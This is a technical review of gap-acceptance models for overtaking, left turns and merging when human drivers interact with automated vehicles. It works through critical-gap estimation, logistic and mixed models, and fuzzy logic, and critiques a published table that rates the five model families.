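# Comparing models of gap acceptance for interactions between people and automated vehicles

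## What a gap-acceptance model must predict when one vehicle is automated

Gap acceptance is the decision whether to move into the space ahead of an approaching vehicle. Drivers make this decision when they overtake on a two-lane road, turn left across oncoming traffic, merge onto a motorway or change lanes. Pedestrians make it when they cross a road without signals. A gap-acceptance model predicts the decision and sometimes its timing. Traffic engineers have built such models for decades. Developers of automated vehicles (AVs) now need them too, because an AV has to plan for whether the people around it will move in front of it.

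A driver following a truck at 45 km/h on a straight two-lane road edges left to see past it. An AV is coming the other way at 99 km/h, 240 metres away. She can accept the gap by overtaking now, or reject it by tucking back in behind the truck and waiting. These figures fall within the range used in the driving-simulator study *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024), where the oncoming vehicle appeared 240 or 280 metres and 6 or 10 seconds away.

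The gap is the room she has, in distance or in time. The distance here is 240 metres. The usual measure in time is time-to-arrival (TTA), the seconds until the approaching vehicle reaches the conflict point if it keeps its current speed. For a driver waiting to turn left the conflict point stays put, so only the oncoming car's speed counts. In overtaking the two vehicles are driving at each other, and Mohammad and colleagues divide the distance by the sum of both speeds:

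TTA = distance / (own speed + oncoming speed) = 240 m / (12.5 m/s + 27.5 m/s) = 6 s

If the AV had been travelling at 41 km/h, the same 240 metres would have given her 10 seconds, but she might not have been able to tell the difference. According to TU Delft's textbook chapter *Gap-acceptance theory and models*, drivers estimate distance fairly well but can hardly estimate the speed of an oncoming vehicle, so they probably assume a speed from the type of road and vehicle. *Opportunities of advanced driver assistance systems towards overtaking* (Hegeman, Brookhuis and Hoogendoorn, 2005) describes people as poor judges of both. Either way, a model that uses only TTA assumes the driver knows something she may not, which is a reason to include distance as a separate input.

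Whether 6 seconds is enough for her depends on her critical gap. *Modeling Gap Acceptance in Overtaking* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2023) defines this as the gap at which a driver is equally likely to overtake and to stay. *Agent-Based Game Theory Modeling for Driverless Vehicles at Intersections* (Rakha, Zohdy and Kamalanathsharma, 2013) uses an older engineering definition, the smallest gap a driver is willing to accept. The two definitions give the same value for a perfectly consistent driver. A real driver who accepts a 6-second gap one day and refuses it the next has no sharp minimum, but there is still a gap she is equally likely to accept or refuse.

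Nobody can observe a critical gap directly. If a driver rejects gaps of 3, 9, 12 and 7 seconds and then accepts one of 19, we can conclude only that her critical gap is between 12 and 19 seconds, as a TU Delft chapter explains. Accepted gaps are a poor substitute for critical gaps because they depend on which gaps occur in the traffic. In the chapter's worked example, the median critical gap is 10 seconds and the median accepted gap is about 12.

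A model must also predict how long the driver takes to decide. Response time runs from the moment she can first judge the gap to the first action that shows her decision. This is hard to measure in overtaking because drivers don't press a button when they decide. *Response times in drivers' gap acceptance decisions during overtaking* (Sevenster, Farah and colleagues, 2023) measures it from the moment the vehicle in front no longer blocks the driver's view of the oncoming one. For an accepted gap, the measurement ends when the car crosses the lane divider, and for a rejected gap, it ends at the peak of the swerve, where the driver begins to steer back. Among the 25 drivers in this simulator study, rejections took about 0.7 seconds longer than acceptances. Sevenster and colleagues acknowledge that some of this difference may come from the choice of end points, since a driver can cross the divider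 before she has made up her mind or decide to reject a gap before she steers back. The 2024 simulator study by Mohammad and colleagues instead ends the measurement for accepted gaps at a burst of acceleration, so the two experiments measure slightly different quantities.

Overtaking decisions take about 1 to 3 seconds on average, and the gap shrinks during that time. At a closing speed of 40 m/s, it shrinks by 80 metres in two seconds, so an initial time to arrival (TTA) of 6 seconds falls to 4. If the AV brakes gently during those two seconds, at 2.5 m/s², the remaining distance is 165 metres instead of 160, and the TTA is 4.7 seconds instead of 4 because the closing speed has also dropped. A model that uses only the initial gap gives the same prediction in both cases because it lacks dynamic updating, the ability to change the prediction when the gap changes during the decision.

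### What automation adds

The evidence is mixed on whether people treat an AV differently from a human-driven vehicle (HDV). Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 recordings from Waymo's automated cars for moments when a human driver changed lanes into the space just ahead of another vehicle. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo car (706 cases) and 9.57 metres ahead of HDVs in the same traffic (3,172 cases). The difference persisted when they compared only events at similar speeds. They suggest that drivers may be exploiting the AV's caution or may have learned that it brakes reliably.

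These are accepted gaps, though, so the textbook's warning applies. Without the gaps that drivers rejected, we can't tell how much of the 2 metres reflects a smaller critical gap and how much reflects a different supply of gaps. Cut-ins at under 5 metres were also less common ahead of the AV (9.1% against 14.4%), so drivers were not uniformly bolder around it.

Experiments also leave it unclear whether drivers accept smaller gaps from AVs than from human-driven vehicles. Mohammad and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that drivers did so in two studies where researchers had told them beforehand how AVs behave, but found no difference in three studies without this briefing.

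Automation matters mainly because engineers can choose an AV's speed from moment to moment, and less because of what people think of AVs. They can have the AV slow slightly to let another driver go, or hold its speed to discourage her. To choose between these, they need to predict what she will do if the gap changes while she is deciding. A model built for vehicles at constant speed was not designed to predict this.

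### Five families of model

Existing gap-acceptance models fall into five broad families. An algorithmic model is an explicit decision procedure that estimates the time available, compares it with the time the manoeuvre needs, and returns "go" or "wait". Some versions use fuzzy logic, which lets a gap count as partly "large" and partly "small". An agent-based model represents each road user as an agent with its own goals and limits that senses the others and responds to them. In the game-theoretic versions, each agent picks the action with the best payoff, given what the others may do. A cognitive model describes the mental process that leads to the decision. The most common kind in traffic research is the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence adds up until it reaches one of two boundaries. The boundary reached gives the choice, and the time taken to reach it gives the response time.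 A logistic model is a statistical regression that converts a weighted sum of gap size and other variables into a probability of acceptance. Researchers estimate the weights from recorded decisions and can include another variable, such as the driver's age, by adding a term. A machine-learning model, such as a neural network or a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote), is also fitted to recorded decisions but requires far fewer assumptions about the form of the relationship. In gap acceptance, it has mostly served as a classifier that takes in a description of the situation and returns "accept" or "reject".

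### Three requirements and a table of ratings

Mohammad and colleagues (2023) asked which of these families suits a human driver overtaking with an AV oncoming. They started from the task analysis by Hegeman and colleagues, who had divided overtaking into five phases and more than twenty sub-tasks, from checking for road signs to judging the distance to the first oncoming vehicle. In 2005, Hegeman and colleagues noted that no driver-assistance system could yet help with judging that distance. Mohammad and colleagues worked with twenty sub-tasks and classed 16 of them as interactive. Eight of these involve implicit communication, in which a movement also sends a message, as when a driver speeds up to insist on going first. Four involve explicit signals and four involve neither. They acknowledge that the count covers only the overtaking driver's behaviour, not the AV's.

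Still, if motion is the main channel between the two vehicles, a model has to take motion in. They arrive at three requirements:

1. Dynamic updating: the model should respond to the AV's motion during the decision.
2. Response time: it should predict when the driver accepts the gap, since a decision of 1 to 3 seconds leaves time for the situation to change.
3. Influencing factors: it should have room for the driver's age, gender and driving style, and for road geometry.

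The case for dynamic updating rests partly on the assumption that drivers react to a change in the AV's speed once the change is large enough to perceive. Hegeman and colleagues cite older work in which a driver following a car at 30 metres needed the distance to change by 3.7 metres before noticing. In the example above, two seconds of gentle braking made a difference of 5 metres at a range of about 160 metres, which the driver could easily miss. A model that tracks the gap to the metre may therefore include changes she doesn't perceive.

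Mohammad and colleagues then rated the five families against the three requirements.

| Requirement | Algorithmic | Agent-based | Cognitive | Logistic | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic updating | no | yes | yes | no | indirect |
| Response time | no | indirect | yes | no | no |
| Influencing factors | no | indirect | indirect | yes | yes |

"Indirect" means roughly that the family can meet the requirement with an addition or a workaround, which differs from cell to cell. Agent-based models, for example, have produced response times only through receding-horizon control, in which the agent plans a short way ahead, acts, and plans again. The response time is the point at which the plan switches from waiting to going, and the model does not represent deliberation. Game-theoretic models must be combined with extended agent models to account for age or road geometry.

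The workaround for cognitive models is to adjust their parameters, for instance by giving older drivers wider decision boundaries if they want more evidence before they commit. Mohammad and colleagues consider this simpler than extending an agent-based model, but they also say it is challenging to represent several factors at once, or to build them into the more advanced drift-diffusion models needed when the gap changes. They did not try it because they lacked data sets that record response times for large samples of drivers, so "indirect" is their judgement of what should be possible.

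They don't explain why machine learning is marked "indirect". The most likely reading is that someone can rerun a trained classifier on each new snapshot of the scene, or train one on a sequence of snapshots, although the standard examples do neither.

The ratings in the table are expert judgements. Mohammad and colleagues rate each family of models for overtaking, but they cite two example papers per family, and several of these are about junctions or pedestrians. They ran no common test and state no scoring rule. They discuss only the two families they find promising, agent-based and cognitive. They mark the agent-based family down for assuming that road users know each other's intentions perfectly and for using payoff functions that may not match how people choose. The rest of the paper develops a model from the cognitive family, which they rated best. The ratings may still be right, but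 they need to be checked against actual models, and two of the cited examples already cast doubt on them.

The left-turn model that Rakha and colleagues present is cited as agent-based. Its agent accepts a gap if it is larger than the driver's own critical gap. This is a threshold rule combined with a detailed representation of the driver and vehicle, so a reader could just as easily classify the model as algorithmic. A "yes" for the whole agent-based family therefore covers quite different kinds of models.

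The other model is in the column marked "no" three times. *Modeling the decision-making in human driver overtaking*, by Stefansson, Jiang and colleagues, describes a driver who takes repeated noisy readings of the oncoming vehicle's position and speed, revises her estimate at every time step, and overtakes once she is confident enough that there is time. This looks much like dynamic updating. The "no" for dynamic updating could still be defended, because the estimate assumes that both vehicles hold their speed, so a braking AV would show up only as a run of readings that don't fit that assumption. The "no" for response time is harder to defend, because the paper plots the time the driver's decision rule takes against the time available.

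## Algorithmic models: threshold rules and fuzzy logic

The simplest gap-acceptance model is a threshold rule, in which a driver accepts any gap longer than her critical gap and rejects any shorter one. According to Mertens, Ruof and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections*, the usual critical gap at junctions with stop signs is about 6 seconds for crossing the main road and about 4 seconds for merging into it. They add that fixed values work only where drivers decide from a standstill at the line. A driver who is still rolling towards the junction may need more or less time to clear it, depending on her speed and distance from it.

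Many versions of the rule therefore calculate the threshold for each situation. In the traffic simulator SUMO, the required gap depends on the shape of the junction and on the vehicle's speed, acceleration and length, so it is longer for a left turn than for a right turn. Jakob (2018), a SUMO developer who explained the rule on a mailing list, knew of no effort to calibrate its time margin, which is 1 second by default. Abhishek, Boon and Mandjes (2018), in *Generalized gap acceptance models for unsignalized intersections*, add impatience and let behavior vary by type of driver and vehicle.

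### Estimating a critical gap from observed choices

A threshold rule needs a critical gap, which nobody can observe. Suppose five drivers at a stop sign make these choices (the figures are invented):

| Driver | Longest gap rejected | Gap accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 s | 6 s |
| B | 4 s | 5 s |
| C | 5 s | 8 s |
| D | 4 s | 7 s |
| E | 6 s | 9 s |

Driver B's critical gap is between 4 and 5 seconds and driver E's is between 6 and 9, so no single value fits everyone. What we can estimate is how critical gaps are distributed across drivers. The standard method is maximum likelihood. For a candidate distribution F, the probability that a driver's critical gap lies between her longest rejected gap r and her accepted gap a is F(a) − F(r). Multiplying these probabilities over all drivers gives the likelihood:

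L = [F(a₁) − F(r₁)] × [F(a₂) − F(r₂)] × …

If critical gaps are spread evenly from 4 to 7 seconds, the five probabilities are 2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1/3, and L is 0.049. An even spread from 4 to 8 seconds gives an L of 0.035. A spread from 5 to 8 seconds gives zero, because the probability for driver B is zero. The first spread fits best because it has the highest L. Its mean is 5.5 seconds, which is 1.5 seconds less than the average accepted gap of 7 seconds.

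Raff's method, which dates from 1950, uses only counts to estimate the critical gap. The estimate is the gap length at which the share of accepted gaps that are shorter equals the share of rejected gaps that are longer. In the example, any value between 5 and 6 seconds works, since one in five accepted gaps is shorter and one in five rejected gaps is longer. Wu (2012), in *Estimating Distribution Function of Critical Gaps at Unsignalized Intersections*, argues that this gives the median critical gap, which is lower than the mean when a few cautious drivers have very long critical gaps.

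Real drivers also sometimes accept a gap shorter than one they have just rejected. The usual maximum-likelihood procedure, developed by Troutbeck, can't use such drivers, and Wu reports that it sometimes discards more than half of the measured gaps. Wu's alternative keeps them all and estimates the distribution as

F(t) = A(t) / [A(t) + 1 − R(t)]

where A(t) and R(t) are the shares of accepted and rejected gaps shorter than t. In Wu's two examples, using every gap lowered the mean critical gap by about 15%. Some of that drop probably comes from counting many very short rejected gaps, which raise R(t). For a consistent driver those rejections carry no information, as the TU Delft chapter points out.

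Estimates of the critical gap can vary considerably with the method used. Sharma, Chakroborty and Chakraborty (2025), in *Modeling gap acceptance behavior allowing for perceptual distortions and exogenous influences*, filmed 2,694 vehicles turning across oncoming traffic at junctions in Kanpur and Bikaner, India. For Kanpur, Raff's method gave a critical gap of 3.70 seconds, Troutbeck's gave 4.61, and their own gave 4.40. They checked each estimate by calculating the average wait it implied. The observed average was 5.34 seconds, compared with 3.42 implied by Raff's estimate and 4.94 by their own. Troutbeck's estimate implied 5.58 seconds, but that method retains only some of the drivers, and those drivers had waited only 4.11 seconds on average.

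Their method assumes that a driver compares her critical gap with the gap she perceives, which may differ from the measured one. In their model, people overestimate short gaps relative to long ones and also make random errors. The fitted values suggest that the overestimation hardly matters. With the values for Kanpur, it lengthens a 2-second gap by about 10% relative to long gaps and a 4-second gap by less than 1%, and few drivers would accept a 2-second gap anyway. The random error is large, but it also includes differences between drivers, because the model gives all drivers the same critical gap under the same conditions.

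The more useful finding is that the critical gap depends heavily on circumstances. For car drivers at Kanpur facing an oncoming car or larger vehicle, it was 6.9 seconds when they had only just arrived and 4.0 seconds after a 10-second wait. Most of the drop came as soon as they had waited at all. Sharma and colleagues suggest that drivers judge gaps more confidently once they have stopped. The drop may also be an effect of the rolling approach that Mertens and colleagues describe, since a driver who has just arrived may not be deciding from a standstill.

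### Overtaking once the driver is confident enough

The overtaking model by Stefansson and colleagues replaces the fixed critical gap with a calculation. The driver compares the time she needs to pass the slow vehicle with the time until she would meet the oncoming one:

time needed = distance to gain / (overtaking speed − slow vehicle's speed) = 24 m / (30 − 25 m/s) = 4.8 s

time available = distance to oncoming vehicle / (overtaking speed + oncoming speed) = 550 m / (30 + 30 m/s) = 9.2 s

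These are the starting values in their simulations. The calculation assumes that she changes lane and reaches her overtaking speed instantly. With perfect information, she would overtake.

In the simulations, though, she takes noisy readings every 0.2 seconds, with standard deviations of 80 metres for the oncoming vehicle's distance and 15 m/s for its closing speed. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, weights each new reading and her existing estimate by their reliability.

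Stefansson and colleagues tried two decision rules. Under the first, the driver takes her current estimate at face value and overtakes if it shows enough time. This led to many unsafe overtakings when time was short. Under the second, she overtakes only if

P(time needed + β < time available) > 1 − δ

Here β is a safety margin in seconds and δ is the risk of error the driver will tolerate. With δ at 0.1, the simulated driver decided almost immediately and was occasionally wrong. With δ at 0.0001, she took longer, especially when little time was available, because she needed more readings to be sure. She hesitated if she initially expected the oncoming vehicle to be closer than it was, and sometimes overtook unsafely if she expected it to be further away.

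The data come from only two people, who overtook 27 and 25 times in a driving simulator. Stefansson and colleagues left the fitting of β and δ to a later experiment, so they could only compare patterns, not measure how well the model predicts anyone's decisions. The drivers' average decision time stayed about the same however much time was available, whereas in the strict version of the model it rises as time gets short. Their decision times also varied more than the model's when there was plenty of time. Stefansson and colleagues suggest that people may partly decide in an all-or-nothing way, but two drivers are too few to tell.

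They also report that neither driver made an unsafe overtaking. This is limited evidence of safety, because they used the duration of each driver's fastest recorded overtaking as the time needed, so any overtaking that the driver finished before meeting the oncoming car would count as safe.

### Fuzzy logic

If the critical gap is 5 seconds, a threshold rule classes a 4.9-second gap as refused and a 5.1-second gap as accepted. Fuzzy logic softens this cutoff by letting a gap belong partly to more than one category. A 5-second gap might be "medium" to degree 0.7 and "large" to degree 0.3. If the rule for medium gaps leads to refusal and the rule for large gaps leads to acceptance, the model combines them into an acceptance index of about 0.3. An index of 0.5 or more counts as "accept".

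Rossi, Gastaldi and colleagues (2012), in *Comparative analysis of random utility models and fuzzy logic models*, built a fuzzy logic model for drivers turning right from a minor road. They recreated a real junction near Venice in a driving simulator, with the gaps in the same order as in the real traffic and the main-road cars at a constant 50 km/h. The 39 drivers made 4,384 decisions and accepted 1,914 gaps. The model's inputs are the size of the gap, the driver's gender, and questionnaire scores for driving anxiety and driving anger. One of its sixty rules is that a female driver with an anxiety score of 1 and an anger score of 2 accepts a large gap.

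Rossi and colleagues compared the fuzzy logic model with a logit model (logistic regression, explained in the next section). They fitted both models to 70% of the decisions, tested them on the other 30%, and compared them using ROC curves. A ROC curve plots the share of acceptances that a model correctly classifies against the share of rejections that it misclassifies as acceptances, for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for guessing.

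| | Logit | Fuzzy |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.983 | 0.967 |
| Decisions predicted correctly | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| Acceptances caught | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| Rejections recognised | 94.2% | 90.0% |

The logit model did slightly better overall, with only about nine more correct predictions out of some 1,300 decisions. The bottom two rows matter more for an AV, because it may have to brake hard if it fails to predict that a driver will pull out, while a false alarm only delays it. At the standard cut-off of 0.5, the fuzzy model missed 4.4% of acceptances and the logit model missed 8.0%. Lowering the logit model's cut-off would also catch more acceptances but produce more false alarms, so this difference isn't a real advantage for fuzzy logic.

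Both models would probably perform worse with new drivers. Rossi and colleagues split the data by decision, so the same person's choices, along with their gender and questionnaire scores, could appear in both parts. The drivers were also young, with an average age of 27, and only eight were women. Few had high scores for anger or anxiety, so the data produced no rules for such drivers.

Rossi and colleagues used one algorithm to set the boundaries of the categories and another to extract the sixty rules from the recorded decisions. In *An Adaptive Neuro-Fuzzy Inference System for Simulation of Pedestrians Behaviour*, Ottomanelli, Caggiani and colleagues (2010) used a neural network to calibrate the categories of a fuzzy model on decisions they had collected in the field, and applied the model to a real pedestrian crossing. This is one of the two models that Mohammad and colleagues cite as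 algorithmic, but it learns from data and could just as well count as machine learning. If they had classed it that way, its ratings would have been "indirect" for dynamic updating and "yes" for influencing factors, instead of "no" for both.

### Do algorithmic models deserve "no" three times?

The "no" rating for influencing factors is wrong for algorithmic models as a whole, because SUMO's rule includes road geometry and the model by Rossi and colleagues includes gender and driving style. The other two ratings are partly right, but "indirect" would fit both better.

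A programmer can easily re-run a threshold rule at every time step, but in overtaking this often doesn't change the decision. TTA normally falls as the vehicles approach each other, so a gap that was too short at first gets shorter. TTA grows only if the AV's deceleration exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the distance. For the overtaking driver in the previous section, that is 40² / 240, or 6.7 m/s², which is very hard braking. If the AV brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s², her TTA keeps falling until the vehicles meet, so the rule never switches from "wait" to "go". Re-running the rule is more useful at junctions, where speeds are lower. If a car is coming at 50 km/h from 70 metres away, braking at about 2.8 m/s² is enough to make the gap grow.

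For the same reason, a plain threshold is limited in what it can predict about response time. If the approaching vehicle holds its speed, the model predicts that the driver accepts the gap immediately or never, but real drivers need time to decide. A threshold can still predict timing if it applies to a quantity that rises during the approach, such as how fast the oncoming vehicle's image grows. A later section discusses this approach for pedestrians. Kovaceva, Bärgman and Dozza (2020) compared four models, including a threshold model, on predicting when a driver starts to steer round a cyclist.

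The model by Stefansson and colleagues produces response times differently, because the driver needs time to become confident. However, it produces them only for acceptances. It outputs "wait" at every step until the driver overtakes, so she never rejects the gap at a particular moment. The model therefore can't reproduce the slower rejections that Sevenster and colleagues measured. Adding a second limit, at which she rejects the gap, would solve this and make the model closely resemble a drift-diffusion model.

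The model's trouble with a braking AV can also be fixed. Its filter assumes constant speed, so it gives each new speed reading less weight than the one before, and only about a tenth after two seconds. By then, gentle braking would have changed the AV's speed by 5 m/s, which is small next to the 15 m/s scatter in the driver's readings. Engineers who track moving objects usually deal with this by allowing for some drift in speed, which keeps recent readings important. How much drift to allow would depend on how well drivers notice braking, and Stefansson and colleagues had not yet based even the 15 m/s figure on perception experiments.

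## Logistic regression: how gap size and driver traits shift the odds

A threshold rule switches from "wait" to "go" at a single gap size. Logistic regression replaces the switch with a curve, on which the probability of acceptance climbs from near 0 for short gaps to near 1 for long ones:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁g + Σ bₖxₖ)))

Here g is the gap, each xₖ is another input, such as the curvature of the road, and the b's are the weights. The sum b₀ + b₁g + Σ bₖxₖ is a score that can take any value, and the rest of the formula converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

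The score is also the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection. Increasing xₖ by one unit therefore multiplies the odds by exp(bₖ), whatever the gap. The effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 98% chance only to 99%.

At the critical gap the probability is one half, so the score is zero. Solving b₀ + b₁g + Σ bₖxₖ = 0 for g gives:

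critical gap = −(b₀ + Σ bₖxₖ) / b₁

Increasing xₖ by one unit changes the critical gap by −bₖ/b₁. Since b₁ is positive, anything that makes acceptance more likely shortens the critical gap. The probability of acceptance rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.4/b₁ seconds, so a larger b₁ makes the curve steeper, and a very large one makes the model nearly a threshold rule.

If the model gives a 5-second gap a 30% chance of being accepted, every driver might accept such a gap 30% of the time, or 30% of drivers might always accept it and the rest never. The TU Delft chapter uses the second interpretation, treating the curve as a distribution of critical gaps across drivers. We can't tell which interpretation is right from only one decision per driver.

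### Left turns at six junctions

Zhou, Ivan and colleagues (2014), in *Gap Acceptance for Left Turns from the Major Road at Unsignalized Intersections*, give coefficients that we can put into the formula. They filmed 967 drivers turning left off a major road at six junctions in Connecticut and recorded 4,652 gaps. Observers at the roadside noted each driver's gender and estimated their age, after practising on about 40 volunteers. This is the model that fitted best once they had dropped the inputs that made no significant difference, with the shifts in critical gap worked out from −bₖ/b₁:

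| Input | Coefficient | Shift in critical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (b₀) | −8.3514 | |
| Gap, per second (b₁) | 1.6710 | |
| Gaps already rejected, per gap | 0.0709 | −0.04 s |
| Mean length of the rejected gaps, per second | 0.1496 | −0.09 s |
| Female driver | −0.6063 | +0.36 s |

The critical gap is 8.3514 / 1.6710 = 5.0 seconds for a man who has not yet rejected a gap. It is (8.3514 + 0.6063) / 1.6710 = 5.4 seconds for a woman in the same position. With a 5-second gap, the man has a 50% chance of accepting and the woman has a 35% chance. If the man rejects ten gaps averaging 2 seconds, his critical gap falls to 4.4 seconds, which is still above the US *Highway Capacity Manual*'s base value of 4.1 seconds for this turn.

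The fall is much smaller than the one Sharma and colleagues found in Kanpur, where most of the fall came as soon as drivers had waited at all. Zhou and colleagues did not record lags (the part of an already open gap that is left when a driver arrives), so their data may miss that initial fall.

They also tried the total length of the rejected gaps as an input, but it explained the decisions less well than the number of rejected gaps did. Their explanation is that people judge elapsed time badly but notice how many gaps they have rejected. They also treat the number as a measure of how heavy the traffic is. A driver who has just rejected eight gaps has good reason to think the next one will be no better.

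The driver's age, the number of lanes, a left-turn lane and the speed limit made no significant difference in most of their models, but these factors may still matter. Only 242 of the 4,652 decisions came from drivers under 25. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between their critical gap and that of drivers aged 65 or over runs from about 0.5 seconds shorter to 0.8 seconds longer, which is wide enough to include an age effect twice the size of the gender effect.

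Six junctions are too few for a regression to do much to separate the effects of road layout from those of traffic. Each junction that Zhou and colleagues studied had a different combination of features, and none had both a high speed limit and a turn lane. Traffic ranged from about 200 vehicles an hour in each direction at the quietest junction to about 1,400 at the busiest. Zhou and colleagues noticed that two-lane roads and missing turn lanes tended to go with light traffic, in which drivers could be choosy about gaps. The speed limits also covered only 30 to 45 mph, and the car that a driver is judging may not be traveling at the limit.

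### When one driver makes several choices

Zhou and colleagues print the full record of one driver, a woman who rejected four gaps and accepted the fifth. Their coefficients give these probabilities for her:

| Gap offered | Predicted chance of acceptance | Her decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 s | 0.3% | rejected |
| 3.8 s | 10% | rejected |
| 4.0 s | 15% | rejected |
| 6.1 s | 87% | rejected |
| 7.0 s | 97% | accepted |

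By the fourth gap, the model's estimate of her critical gap is about 4.9 seconds. If she was consistent, it was actually between 6.1 and 7 seconds. She may be a cautious person, or have had a slow car or a child in the back. Whatever the reason, it probably affected all five decisions.

Ordinary logistic regression treats the 4,652 decisions as if each came from a different driver, although each driver made about five on average. The error matters most for inputs such as gender, which stay the same for all of a driver's decisions. A few very cautious women who each reject fifteen gaps would count as dozens of independent pieces of evidence about women, and the estimate would seem more certain than it is.

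There are two usual remedies. Zhou and colleagues used generalized estimating equations, which keep the formula above but allow for correlation between decisions by the same driver. The analyst picks a pattern for the correlation. In the autoregressive pattern, for instance, it is α between one decision and the next, α² between decisions two apart, and so on. The procedure estimates the coefficients, uses the errors to estimate the correlation, and repeats both steps until the coefficients settle. The final coefficients describe drivers on average.

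The other remedy is a mixed model, which gives each driver i a personal term uᵢ:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + uᵢ + b₁g + Σ bₖxₖ)))

The term is a random effect, meaning that the analyst assumes the uᵢ follow a bell curve around zero and estimates its width. Each driver's critical gap then differs from the typical one by −uᵢ/b₁. For the woman in the table, a critical gap of 6.5 seconds would need a uᵢ of about −2.6. An AV meeting her for the first time has no data on her uᵢ, so its first estimate has to come from the population. After she turns down a 6-second gap, the AV can use a mixed model to revise that estimate, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' model the rejection raises the predicted probability that she will accept the next gap.

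Their coefficient for rejected gaps may be too small because cautious drivers reject more gaps, so a driver who has rejected many is more likely to be cautious. This counteracts the effect of any growing impatience, and a model without driver-specific terms estimates only the net effect. In *Investigating Mixed Logit Analysis of Critical Headways at a Single-Lane Instrumented Roundabout*, Hainen let the coefficients vary both between drivers and over each driver's successive decisions. The data came from 29,403 vehicles that had each rejected at least two gaps at a roundabout, and the results suggest that drivers may change their critical gap as they wait.

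Each driver in the overtaking experiment by Sevenster and colleagues faced 84 gaps, so their mixed model accounts for personal differences with a random effect for each driver, but uses the same slopes for everyone. Its score is −17.478 + 0.0475 × distance in metres + 0.8373 × own speed in m/s. At 10 m/s the critical gap is about 192 metres, and each additional metre per second shortens it by about 18 metres.

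The speed effect has another possible explanation. Sevenster and colleagues found that drivers sped up while making a decision that ended in acceptance, and they suggest that people may adjust their speed to the option they are leaning towards. A driver already leaning towards overtaking when the oncoming car comes into view may therefore be going faster. An AV can still treat a car speeding up as a warning under either explanation, but it is less safe to conclude that going faster causes drivers to accept shorter gaps.

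### Wanting to pass, and accepting the gap

A driver behind a truck can choose never to overtake, whereas a driver waiting to turn left usually has to turn eventually. In the TU Delft chapter's sketch of overtaking, around 20% of drivers never overtake, so their critical gap is infinite. The logistic curve can't represent these drivers because it always approaches 100% acceptance for long gaps.

Farah and Toledo (2010), in *Passing behavior on two-lane highways*, therefore split the decision in two:

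P(pass) = P(wants to pass) × P(accepts the gap)

Suppose a driver has a 60% chance of wanting to pass, and the gap is exactly her critical gap, which she would accept half the time if she wanted to pass. The chance that she passes is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. If we fitted a single logistic curve, we would attribute the 30% to the gap being too short for her and overestimate her critical gap. Farah and Toledo found that including the desire to pass significantly improved how well the model explained passing.

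Their data came from 100 drivers in a fixed-base simulator at the Technion in Israel. The road was level and free of junctions, and each run was 7.5 km long in good daylight. They varied four things, with two levels of each:

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Curve radius | 300–400 m | 1,500–2,500 m |
| Mean gap in oncoming traffic | 10.3 s | 18.0 s |
| Speed of vehicles ahead | two-thirds at 40–80 km/h | two-thirds at 80–120 km/h |
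| Speed of oncoming vehicles | two-thirds at 40–80 km/h | two-thirds at 80–120 km/h |

That makes 16 scenarios, and each person drove four. Farah (2016), in *When Do Drivers Abort an Overtaking Maneuver on Two-Lane Rural Roads?*, divided the scenarios among the drivers so that the study could still estimate the effect of each factor and each pair of factors, although it could not separate out the three-way combinations.

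Toledo and Farah report in *Drivers’ passing behaviour on two-lane highways* that drivers passed in 696 of the 14,654 gaps they met, or 4.7%. Drivers were more likely to want to pass when the vehicle ahead kept them further below their preferred speed, and when they were closer behind it. The desire to pass also grew slightly during the experiment, possibly because drivers wanted to finish it.

Among drivers who wanted to pass, the critical gap was longer when their own speed was lower, when the vehicle ahead was faster or was a truck, and when the road curved tightly. Younger drivers had significantly shorter critical gaps than older ones, while gender made no significant difference. Zhou and colleagues had found an effect of gender but not of age. The two studies differ in manoeuvre, country and method, so neither refutes the other, but an engineer could not safely apply the age or gender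 coefficient from one study to the other's setting.

When the oncoming vehicle was faster, the critical gap became shorter in seconds but longer in metres. It would have stayed the same in metres if drivers judged gaps purely by distance, or in seconds if they judged purely by time. The result falls in between, as we would expect if drivers notice the speed of an oncoming car but don't fully allow for it.

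Farah and Toledo also included a random effect for each driver in both parts of the model. It raised the desire to pass and lowered the critical gap, and they interpret it as a mixture of aggressiveness and skill. A driver's desire to pass is therefore evidence of a shorter critical gap. If a driver has closed up behind a truck and is edging out to look past it, an oncoming AV should expect that she will probably accept a somewhat shorter gap than the average driver would.

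One limit on using the critical gaps themselves is that they depend on how a gap is defined. Toledo and Farah measure it as the time between two successive oncoming vehicles, at the moment the driver meets the first. If the second vehicle is 500 metres behind the first and doing 25 m/s, it will reach that spot 20 seconds later, so the gap is 20 seconds. But a driver coming towards it at 22 m/s will meet it in under 11 seconds. In *Alternative definitions of passing critical gaps*, Toledo and Farah (2011) fitted three models to simulator data and found that the choice of definition significantly affected how well a model explained passing.

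The other limit is that the data come from a simulator. Llorca and Farah (2016), in *Passing Behavior on Two-Lane Roads*, compared data from this experiment with passes on real roads in Spain. Drivers passing a car spent similar times in the oncoming lane, averaging 6.7 seconds in the simulator and 7.2 on the road. But the critical gap was lower in the simulator, and drivers there left less time to spare when an oncoming vehicle was close enough to force them back. Llorca and Farah attribute this to the absence of real danger, though the simulator drivers were also younger (33 on average against 41) and from another country. If the lack of danger makes everyone bolder by the same amount, it changes only b₀, and the shifts −bₖ/b₁ would still hold on a real road. Nobody has shown that it does, and the lack of danger may affect older drivers differently from younger ones.

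### Why the standard model is silent on timing

A logistic model of gap acceptance uses binary outcomes. A driver who pulls out after 0.8 seconds and one who pulls out after 2.5 both go into the data as a 1, so the model cannot recover the difference in timing. Sevenster and colleagues had measured response times, but their logistic model could not use them, so they fitted a separate linear regression.

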